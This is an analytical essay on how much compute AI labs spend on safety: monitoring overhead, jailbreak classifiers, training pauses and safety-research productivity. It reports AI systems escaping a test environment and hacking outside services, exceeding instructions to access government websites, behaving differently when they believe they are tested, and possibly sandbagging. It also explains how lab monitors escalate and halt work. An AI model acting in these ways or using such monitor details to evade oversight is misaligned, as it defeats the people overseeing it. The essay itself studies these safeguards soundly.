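Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI do not seem to have published a figure comparable to Anthropic's. Globes reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call to slow down. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said labs should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to ensure that models are safe, according to Ghaffary. None of these positions requires a company to publish how it uses its chips.

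Soni notes that the day before Anthropic released its measurements, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, starting with six cases. Such reports may be more useful than a compute share for learning what can go wrong with a model, but they don't show how much OpenAI spends on preventing it.

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai have published detailed financial accounts, but Epoch AI's breakdown of them has no separate line for safety. Their safety spending could have been anything from almost nothing to a substantial part of their research budgets.

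A lab has little to gain from being the next to publish its safety share, because a low figure would attract criticism and a high one could worry investors who expect the chips to earn money. Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and acknowledges that comparing labs would require a common method and independent checks, according to IT之家. It has released its methods so that others can use them.

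The AI Futures Project wants labs to disclose much more than one percentage. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that labs regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that auditors verify the reports. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they use. Readers could then judge whether the work a lab calls safety research really is safety research.

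Reports every two weeks would largely keep one unusual week from distorting the figures, and a full breakdown would establish the total against which safety's share is measured. Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, auditors could confirm that a lab had cut capability research from two thirds of its compute to a fifth, but couldn't tell whether safety research was getting 4 percent or 8 percent.

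## What monitoring and delays cost

Anthropic's 6 percent figure leaves out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, and a share of compute can't measure what a lab loses by waiting. Monitoring and delays both increased in 2026, when OpenAI began monitoring much more of its internal research and both companies held back training runs or new models for weeks at a time.

### Checking everything cheaply and a little of it thoroughly

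In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, and four other services (Fortune, August 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company expanded afterwards.

A small detector checks the language model's internal activity for signs of trouble at every token, which is a word or piece of a word. It passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator that takes more compute to run, and further investigators take more still. They review the model's tool use, any written reasoning and the full sequence of events, looking for things like data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. For the most serious alerts, the system pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the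 alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the work.

With one detector and one kind of investigator, the monitoring overhead is

overhead = c + f × k

where c is the detector's compute as a fraction of the compute it monitors, f is the fraction of work that it escalates, and k is the compute needed to investigate a piece of work, as a multiple of what the work itself used. Say the detector adds 2 percent, escalates 6 percent of the work, and each investigation takes three times as much compute as the work under review. Then

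0.02 + 0.06 × 3 = 0.20

or 20 percent. I chose these three numbers to match OpenAI's estimate, which is that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI gives only the total and adds that it varies a lot between training and evaluation jobs. An investigation can take more compute than the original work if the investigator is a bigger model, or if it reasons at length about what it reads.

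In this example, a detector that used no compute would lower the overhead only to 18 percent, while halving escalations would lower it to 11 percent. Most escalations are probably false alarms. If serious misbehaviour were as rare as the actions that Anthropic's monitors blocked, about one in 47,000, a detector that escalated 6 percent of actions would start around 2,800 investigations for every real case. OpenAI could save compute by making the detector less sensitive, but some real cases would then never reach the investigators, so low overhead alone doesn't show that a monitor is good.

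Adding a middle stage is a better way to save. Suppose the most thorough investigation takes ten times as much compute as the work it reviews. Sending it every escalated case would bring the overhead to 62 percent. If a lighter investigator, at half the compute of the original work, looks at those cases first and passes on a tenth of them, the overhead is

0.02 + 0.06 × (0.5 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.11

The formula leaves out the cost of stopping work. If a false alarm idles 20,000 chips for three hours, it wastes 60,000 chip-hours, or $120,000 at $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company later built for stopping jobs. The system connects to every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. It also halts output if the system itself goes down, evidently because OpenAI would rather risk a software fault interrupting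 a lot of research than run models it can't stop.

### From the monitored work to the whole company

OpenAI's 20 percent is a share of the inference compute it monitors, and The Next Web points out that the company didn't say how much of its total compute that is. If q is the fraction of all compute that goes to monitored inference, the cost to the company is

0.20 × q

The table works this out for three levels of coverage, and for a much cheaper monitor.

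| Share of all compute under monitoring | Added compute at 20% overhead | Added compute at 1% overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.5% |

At 20 percent coverage, monitoring would take about as much compute as Anthropic seems to use for safety research. At 50 percent, it would take more than twice as much.

OpenAI's estimate is relative to inference compute, and inference is only part of reinforcement learning. If inference takes 70 percent of a run's compute, monitoring that adds 20 percent to inference compute adds 14 percent to the run's total.

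OpenAI has been expanding its monitoring, which used to concentrate on frontier models in use inside the company and on frontier reinforcement learning runs. It now requires the new system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7, after early evidence that an unreleased model named Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, it extended the requirement to everything Astra does with tools. A rule with a fixed capability threshold covers more work each year, because new models pass the threshold and old ones go out of use. So monitoring could take a growing share of OpenAI's compute even if the overhead stayed at 20 percent.

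The company's researchers also run far more AI agents than they used to. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of agent inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. If the monitoring covered all the agents of a researcher who used $7,000 a day, it would add about $1,400 a day at those prices, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

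An OpenAI spokesperson said the company won't pass the cost of monitoring on to customers, The Next Web reports, so OpenAI has to pay for the monitoring chips some other way. If it kept a monitored project's total compute fixed, the project would have to do a sixth less inference to make room for the monitor.

### How Anthropic made its classifiers cheaper

Anthropic has published overhead figures for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, and the overhead fell sharply within a year. The classifiers help stop people from using jailbreaks to get dangerous help from Claude, for example with chemical or biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that resisted jailbreaks well in testing but used a lot of compute and refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic reports that an updated version reduced both problems but still increased compute use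 by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The extra compute and refusals limited how widely the company could use it, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

Monitoring can take less compute if it reuses calculations the main model has already done. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to filter requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet would raise inference costs by about 25 percent. The filter has to process the whole text from the beginning, even though the larger model processes it too. Anthropic's researchers tried building a filter that used the main model's calculations instead. A language model runs text through a long series of layers, and their best method needed only as much extra computation as one layer. In a model with 80 layers of equal size, that would add 1.25 percent to the computation.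 OpenAI's detectors use a model's internal activity in a similar way.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* applies a low-compute check first to customer traffic. The paper compares several designs, with the previous generation's overhead set at 100. A more accurate classifier that reads the user's request and Claude's answer together had an overhead of 150. Screening traffic first with a low-compute classifier and escalating only suspicious exchanges reduced the overhead to 27.8. The version for real products had an overhead of 3.5, about a fortieth of the single accurate classifier's.

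The overhead formula implies that the second stage handled less than 18.5 percent of the traffic (27.8/150), if it used the same classifier that scored 150. The share is below 18.5 percent because the first stage accounts for some of the 27.8.

If the previous generation still increased compute use by 23.7 percent, the new system increases it by about 0.8 percent. This estimate is rough because the previous-generation system in the comparison refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, so it wasn't identical to the version Anthropic described in early 2025, and its overhead may have been different. But even if its overhead had been twice as large, the new system would add less than 2 percent. The product version refused 0.05 percent of traffic, slightly more than the two-stage design's 0.036 percent, so Anthropic accepted a few more unnecessary refusals while using much less compute. The product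 version also did better than the earlier designs in security testing, so Anthropic didn't save compute by weakening the safeguard.

OpenAI may not be able to cut its 20 percent as much. Anthropic's classifiers check conversations for a few kinds of dangerous content, while OpenAI's monitors check long tasks with tools for many kinds of misbehaviour, and a single step in those tasks can look harmless when read without the rest. OpenAI's first stage already uses little compute, so its estimate presumably includes the easiest saving. Better detectors could still reduce false alarms, which probably take up most of the compute.

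Monitoring could also come to require more compute and time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the company's ability to rely on models' written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Using written reasoning as evidence takes little extra compute because the model produces it anyway. As it becomes less reliable, labs will need other evidence, which may take more compute to get. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If he is right, the main burden of weak monitoring will be the time a lab has to wait before it can safely continue.

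### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI had to wait like this twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller runs and evaluations continued, partly to test whether the new safeguards worked.

The disruption went beyond those two weeks. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume. In mid-August many were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure environments, and the company wrote that meeting its new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety and alignment jobs first, which gave safety researchers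 an advantage they don't usually have, although it didn't necessarily give them more chips.

A lab that pauses alone also risks losing ground to its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that a few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) later reported that after incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic had paused some cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models. Fortune (2026) noted in September that both companies were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings. Both slowed down in the same summer, so they may not have lost much ground to each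 other, but OpenAI presumably couldn't count on that when it stopped.

Pausing may also have saved OpenAI the time and money it takes to replace experienced researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued to Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left without the pause. A lab should weigh that saving against the cost of a two-week delay.

The second pause began in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates this pause from September 20 to October 1. On October 23, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models,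 now with no internet access during frontier training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

Making training safe enough to resume also used compute. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment on a large scale, to find weaknesses before other models could. OpenAI now believes labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, as it explains in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. If preparing that documentation delayed each run by three days, a lab with ten runs a year would lose 30 run-days, even if it never announced a pause.

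OpenAI also decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra on schedule. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want persistence in an agent, so this made the decision more expensive. OpenAI had already used the compute to train the model, but it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, so it lost only the extra business the newer version would have brought in. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

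### What Anthropic's six weeks cost

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for laws to slow frontier AI and listed steps Anthropic was already taking on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his account of the main delay. Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mostly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted this. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* (Global News).

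Anthropic's accounts allow a rough comparison of what the delay costs in chips and in sales. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's compute cost about $428 million a week. Suppose the pre-training run would have used a tenth of that. A six-week delay would then free about $257 million of compute for other uses. If the best of those uses is worth 80 percent as much as the pre-training run, Anthropic loses about $51 million.

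The late arrival of the model probably costs much more. At the third quarter's rate, six weeks of revenue come to about $7.8 billion. If the new model would raise revenue by 10 percent and reaches customers six weeks late, Anthropic misses roughly

0.10 × $7.8 billion = $780 million

in sales. The 10 percent is a guess, and some of the missing revenue would have gone to costs such as partner fees. But the chip loss would have to be many times larger than in this example to match it.

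Anthropic may also be able to make up some of the time. If its usable compute keeps doubling every six months, as its compute spending did up to mid-2026, it will have about 17 percent more after a six-week wait. A run that would have taken 12 weeks in November could then take a little over 10, if the company gives it the same share of its chips. The release would slip by about four weeks instead of six. But the delay would cost more if customers moved to a competitor in the meantime and stayed there.

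Investors didn't seem alarmed by the announcement, as Anthropic's shares were up about 10 percent that day, according to Global News. But one day's rise is weak evidence about the cost of the delay, because the shares had been volatile since the company's stock market debut earlier that month and shareholders may have been reacting to something else.

Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one model. It will wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but says even a short wait keeps a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately.

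The wait sets research back less than its length suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would speed up their work by 10 percent, they lose 1.4 days of progress in a 14-day wait and 6 to 9 days in the longer one. The loss grows with the improvement from one model to the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If a single new model had that effect on its own, a 14-day wait would lose researchers nearly 14 days of progress at the old pace. Anthropic chose a much shorter wait for itself than Amodei recommends, as the three-company example would lead us to expect from a lab that can't be sure its rivals will wait too.

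### Where Astra's chips went

When a delay frees chips, they don't necessarily go to safety research. OpenAI published unusually direct evidence on this in *Research acceleration*, which shows how many GPUs its reinforcement learning jobs received before and after two sets of restrictions.

The first set affected many kinds of work at once. On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that gives training jobs a closed-off space to run code. It soon restored the service with tighter limits. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

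The second set applied only to Astra. From August 7, OpenAI required the model to run in higher-security environments. The next week, the GPU allocation for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. The allocation for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

These three percentages also reveal how large Astra's share was. Let A be the Astra-class allocation before the change and O the allocation of all other models. The gain on one side was about 85 percent of the loss on the other, so

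0.172 × O ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A

and O was about 2.9 times A. Out of every 100 GPUs in these workloads, Astra-class models therefore had about 26. They lost 15, other models gained 13, and the total fell by only about 2 percent.

OpenAI thinks researchers moved some of their training and experiments to models that the new rules didn't cover, which matches what staff told the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* gives the same explanation and notes that this happened at a company that wanted its restriction to work. The evidence covers only reinforcement learning during one week at one company, and the other models' allocation might have grown that week anyway. But substitution is the simplest explanation, since the drop for the covered models and the rise for the others happened together and were nearly the same size.

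OpenAI restricted work on Astra to keep a potentially dangerous model in secure environments, and that work did fall by more than half while teams moved it there. The restriction did less to slow AI research in general. Some of the redirected compute probably still advances the frontier, because a training method that works on a smaller model may later work on Astra too. Over 2026, OpenAI's researchers each ran more and more experiments, and the number reached a record in August, the month of the restrictions.

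### Why slowing one model doesn't fund safety research

OpenAI's chips were in demand as soon as Astra stopped using them. A capability researcher with experiments waiting could start using them within days, while a safety team that wanted to scale up would first need a plan, people and permission. Unless a manager reserves the freed compute, it will tend to go to whoever is ready to use it. If teams shared it in the same proportions as Anthropic's research compute, safety would get 6 percent, or about one of the 15 GPUs that Astra lost out of every 100.

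Restricting a model can reduce safety work, because it can keep out safety researchers along with everyone else. OpenAI notes that most of the Astra-class compute between July 20 and August 6 went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. If that was still true in the last week before the new rules, at least 13 of Astra's 26 GPUs were running such tests. Afterwards Astra had only about 10 or 11 GPUs, so these tests must have shrunk by almost a fifth, even if Astra did nothing else. OpenAI may have finished some of them or moved them to other models.

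Stronger safeguards also compete for the same chips. If a lab responds to an incident by monitoring another tenth of its compute at 20 percent overhead, it needs 2 percent more compute. The monitoring makes the models it runs today safer, but leaves less compute for research into problems the monitors can't solve.

OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to compute when new controls apply to it. For example, a lab could decide in advance that safety teams get first claim on any chips that a pause frees. OpenAI made a separate decision of this kind in August, when it shifted resources towards safety. Proposals to require pacing by law would need a similar provision if they are also meant to fund safety research.

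A delay can still help safety researchers who get no extra chips, because it gives them more time before the next model arrives. At the earlier estimate of $17 million a week, Anthropic's safety teams would use about $100 million of compute during the six-week delay. They would have used that compute anyway, but the delay lets them use it before pre-training starts, while the company can still change how it trains the model.

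## How much safety an extra unit of compute buys

Anthropic could double its safety teams' compute for roughly another $17 million a week. That wouldn't necessarily double what they learn, because they may also be short of people, ideas or ways to check results.

### Compute, researchers and ideas

A production function is a formula for how much output a set of inputs yields. Suppose a safety team handles one project at a time. It takes i weeks to find an idea worth testing, r weeks for the researchers to do their part, and c weeks to run the experiments on the team's chips. Let I, R and C be the team's supply of ideas, researchers and compute, as multiples of what it has now. Then

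projects per year = 52 / (i/I + r/R + c/C)

Extra compute saves a safety team more time when experiments take up more of each project. One hypothetical team is short of compute, so its projects take 12 weeks: 2 to find an idea, 2 for the researchers' work and 8 for experiments. Doubling its compute cuts the total to 8 weeks, and it finishes 50 percent more projects a year. A second hypothetical team has plenty of chips but needs 8 weeks to find a good idea, 3 for the researchers' work and 1 for experiments, so doubling its compute saves only half a week.

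| Input doubled | Extra output, team short of compute | Extra output, team short of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 50% | 4% |
| Researchers | 9% | 14% |
| Ideas | 9% | 50% |

Even unlimited chips would only triple the output of the team that is short of compute, because each project would still need 4 weeks of thought and work. Real teams run several projects at once, so the stages overlap. If they overlapped completely, the slowest stage would limit output, and doubling compute would double the output of the team that is short of it and do nothing for the other team. The formula also measures output in finished projects, and a finished project may remove a lot of danger or none.

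OpenAI turned down its superalignment team's requests for chips, so the team was probably short of compute. But the refusals don't show what the team would have achieved with those chips.

### Large and small experiments

Research agendas differ enormously in how much compute they need. Some researchers try to align a model by shaping the data it learns from in pre-training. According to Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, later training can undo this. A model that starts with well-meaning thoughts can learn to bend them to fit the goal if it then gets a lot of reinforcement learning on very hard goals. A convincing test of the approach therefore has to include the later training.

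At the chip speed and price used earlier, pre-training one model with 10^25 operations costs about $22 million, which is more than Anthropic's safety teams seem to use in a week. Comparing three datasets at that scale would cost $66 million. Researchers could train smaller models with a hundredth of the operations for about $220,000 each, but a small model may not show the problem they are looking for.

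Changing only the last stage of training can cost much less. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of GPT-3's training compute. The same share of the $22 million model's training cost would be under $440,000. This is a low estimate for newer models, which get much more reinforcement learning.

At the other extreme, a recent advance in interpretability came from studying a model released in 2019. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes how Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, went back to GPT-2 XL. The model has 307,200 neurons, small units that respond to patterns in the input. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 percent of them. After working with modern AI tools, he now thinks about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

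Running GPT-2 XL on a billion tokens takes about 3 × 10^18 operations, or $7 of chip time on the same assumptions. The AI tools presumably cost far more, but the project didn't need a frontier lab's chips. Part of the progress came from looking at neurons differently. In a separate image model, for example, one neuron responded to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed arbitrary until Cammarata noticed that it responded to pointed things in general.

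Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that explanations of individual neurons can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron that looks harmless might act differently in combination with others. The method may also not scale to frontier models, which have millions of neurons. Testing whether it does would take more compute, so an idea that takes little compute to try can lead to a compute-intensive experiment if it works.

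*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an interpretability method that starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns the numbers inside the model into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for rebuilding them accurately, so the description has to carry information about them. Because both parts are copies of the model, training them for a model ten times as large takes roughly ten times as much compute per example.

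A research agenda can also use a lot of money without producing a useful tool. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how tens of millions of dollars went into interpretability after researchers learned in 2023 to map combinations of neurons to concepts. Different teams then produced different maps of the same AI, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks like lie detection. Doubling the compute would mostly have produced larger maps with the same problems.

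### Agents turn compute into labour

The production function treats researchers and compute as separate inputs, but AI agents make that distinction less clear. A team that can't hire another programmer can use compute to run an agent instead.

In OpenAI's research organisation, median use of the company's coding agent, Codex, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. The blogger Simon Willison reads the company's chart of median daily spending as near zero in February, about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. The top tenth of researchers each use more than $7,000 of agent time a day at the prices customers pay, which would come to more than $1.75 million over a 250-day working year. "Researchers" here includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

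By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, the agents had run for less time than the people worked. If labs divide agents between teams in the same way as other compute, a small safety share now means a smaller workforce too. Safety's share of all research labour is

(h + a × s) / (1 + a)

where h is its share of the human researchers, s is its share of the agents, and a is the number of agent-workdays per human workday.

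Suppose safety has 20 percent of the people and 6 percent of the agents. Without agents, it would have 20 percent of the labour. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 units of agent labour to one of human labour, its share would be 9.4 percent, and at a ratio of 10 it would be 7.3 percent, even if no safety researcher had left. The decline would be smaller if safety teams used agents more heavily than other teams do. Safety seems to have made up 12 percent of AI-led research at Anthropic. With that share of the agents and a ratio of 3.1, it would have 14 percent of the labour.

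But an agent-workday measures only how long an agent ran. If each were worth a tenth of a human workday, the drop would be from 20 to 17 percent. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people still had to step in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced.

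In mid-2026, running agents probably didn't have to take much compute away from safety experiments. Anthropic takes in about $6.84 for each dollar of compute. If the ratio is the same at OpenAI, $7,000 of agent time uses about $1,000 of compute. A hundred safety researchers who each used that much a day would use about $500,000 in a five-day week, or 3 percent of the $17 million a week that Anthropic's safety teams seem to have. But median spending on agents at OpenAI roughly quadrupled between June and late August, and two more increases of that size would raise that share to almost half.

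Compute may not limit the typical researcher's use of agents either. Kahn thinks a few people are comfortable running many agents at once, while most use them sparingly and hesitantly. If he is right, training the hesitant users could add more labour than buying chips, at least until they use agents as much as the heaviest users do.

In its November study of Anthropic, METR was confident that the recent doubling in the pace of capability progress didn't come from faster growth in training compute, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI help with research. It also saw no strong sign that a lack of compute for experiments would stop further progress within a year, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. These findings are about capability research, which already gets most of the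 chips, so a safety team with a few percent of them could still be held up by a lack of compute.

### Safety research by AI agents

AI systems have already done some safety work that people couldn't have done at the same scale. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched for other cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how agents helped search about 141,000 transcripts of what a model did and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

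The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 percent, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

If a person needed five minutes for each flagged transcript, reading them all would take about 380 working years and cost $38 million at $50 an hour. At ten cents a transcript, also an invented figure, Claude's review would cost $920,000. Compute was clearly the better way to get this labour. The search found the known incidents again, which is a good sign, but that doesn't show how many unknown ones it missed, particularly among the 98 percent of transcripts that Claude never reviewed in the second stage.

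Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested agents on a task closer to research, in which they had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than those without them, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misbehave. The autoencoders also helped people audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release by revealing cases in which Claude believed it was in a test but didn't mention it. Their training doesn't guarantee that their descriptions of a model's activations are true, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

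Someone could check the answers in both jobs, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents and the researchers knew what they had done to the misaligned model. METR warns that the speed-up it measured may apply only to well-specified tasks that software or a language model can grade, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Improving a coding score is usually such a task, but judging whether a model would behave well in an untested situation is not. Agents may therefore speed up capability research more than safety research, even when both get the same compute.

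Agents also don't yet replace the people with the best ideas. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### When nobody can judge the results

Pachocki gives a strong reason to doubt that compute is the main constraint. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, and he thinks they probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. For now, he considers the ability to test alignment methods "arguably even more important" than the methods themselves.

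Suppose a project takes 1 week for the idea, 6 for the researchers' work, 2 for the experiments and 3 to judge whether the result is right. If agents cut the 6 weeks to 1.5, output rises by 60 percent, but judging grows from 25 to 40 percent of the project's time. Halving the time needed for judging would then raise output by another 25 percent, while doubling the compute for experiments would raise it by only 15 percent. A lab that judged its results carelessly could finish more projects, but it might rely on safeguards that don't work.

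Labs can't test a model in every situation it will meet, so OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes using narrower tests and observations. The results can be hard to interpret. For example, some models often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure, and the researchers were surprised to find that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests still helped to rank models, since those that scored better also tended to behave better in use.

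METR found similar uncertainty in Anthropic's case for the safety of its own models. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

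The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't remove anything from it. If the reviewers are right, running the same tests more often would produce more evidence of the kind they already distrust.

Extra compute can sometimes help a lab judge how well its safety tests work. The lab could train models with deliberate flaws and count how many flaws the tests catch. If the tests catch 14 out of 20, the true detection rate is probably between 48 and 85 percent. If they catch 56 out of 80, it is probably between 59 and 79 percent, so four times the compute roughly halves the uncertainty. But if flaws that arise by accident look different from the deliberate ones, adding more deliberate flaws won't tell the lab how well its tests catch the accidental ones.

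A shortage of trusted people also limits how much work a lab can safely get from agents. Anthropic's report discusses "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model performs slightly below its ability across many tasks. A model that did this in safety research might produce experiments that look competent but miss the problem. Someone has to check its work, and another copy of the same model may not help if it has the same flaw.

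Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full explanation of how neural networks work. It now focuses more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team changed direction partly because it needs better ways to see what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and the company also needs to find out why its models misbehaved in recent incidents. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change in 2025, which Smith describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

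Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while turning its internal activity into text is proving practical. Anthropic's production monitors increasingly use tools that do this, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The team is therefore getting more out of its compute by choosing different projects, which supports the view that ideas matter. But the new work may also need more chips, because a tool that reads a model's internal activity in production has to run continuously.

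Pachocki's account of past progress gives compute a larger role than his emphasis on testing suggests. He says algorithmic advances tend to come where researchers have a lot of compute, and that advances in alignment have been closely tied to general AI progress. In his two examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback helped create the first AI assistants, and monitoring a model's written reasoning became possible only when labs built models that reason. Both examples are accurate, though he works for a company that wants to keep building larger models. If good safety ideas often come from large experiments, a team with few chips may also have fewer ideas.

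### What outside money can and can't replace

Governments and donors can pay for researchers, rented chips and work on models that anyone can download. Cammarata's project shows that studying an old public model can still lead to new ideas. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released both their training code and the autoencoders they had trained for popular open models, so outsiders can use the method without paying to repeat all of the training.

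Outside funding buys less compute when researchers need a closed model. If they pay customer prices and Anthropic's average of $6.84 in revenue per dollar of compute applies, a $1 million grant buys the use of about $146,000 of compute. A lab with spare chips of its own would get nearly seven times as much for the same money. Labs can close this gap by giving researchers free use of their models. According to Chan and Huamani, METR relies on donations and accepts access and tokens from labs, but not payment.

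Donors can also pay for people whose judgement doesn't depend on a lab's salary. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that broad analysis and deep access let METR produce a risk assessment without the caveats its earlier projects needed. For the November study, Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores, compute data and about 15 interviews with staff, but kept most of the evidence METR found most informative out of the public version.

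Grant money can't buy access to unreleased models, the environments labs train them in, or 481 million internal transcripts unless a lab agrees to share them. Research on how the next frontier model learns to misbehave also has to happen while the lab is training it, on the same chips.

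## Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

A lab that gives safety researchers more chips has fewer left for customers or capability research. In a model last revised in November 2026, Gan works out which of the two should give up the chips. The choice affects risk as well as cost, because taking chips from capability research, unlike taking them from customers, delays dangerous AI models.

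### How the model works

The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can fully automate programming and ends when it beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The lab gives a share x of its compute to capability research, s to safety research and i to customers:

x + s + i = 1

At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. The lab's total compute, K, doubles every six months regardless of how the lab divides it.

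Capability grows at the speed

φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

where φ(F) is the productivity of research with a model of capability F. It rises tenfold over the takeoff, because better AI helps with the research. The elasticity, ε, measures how strongly speed responds to compute. Gan sets it at one half, so a lab needs four times the compute to double its speed.

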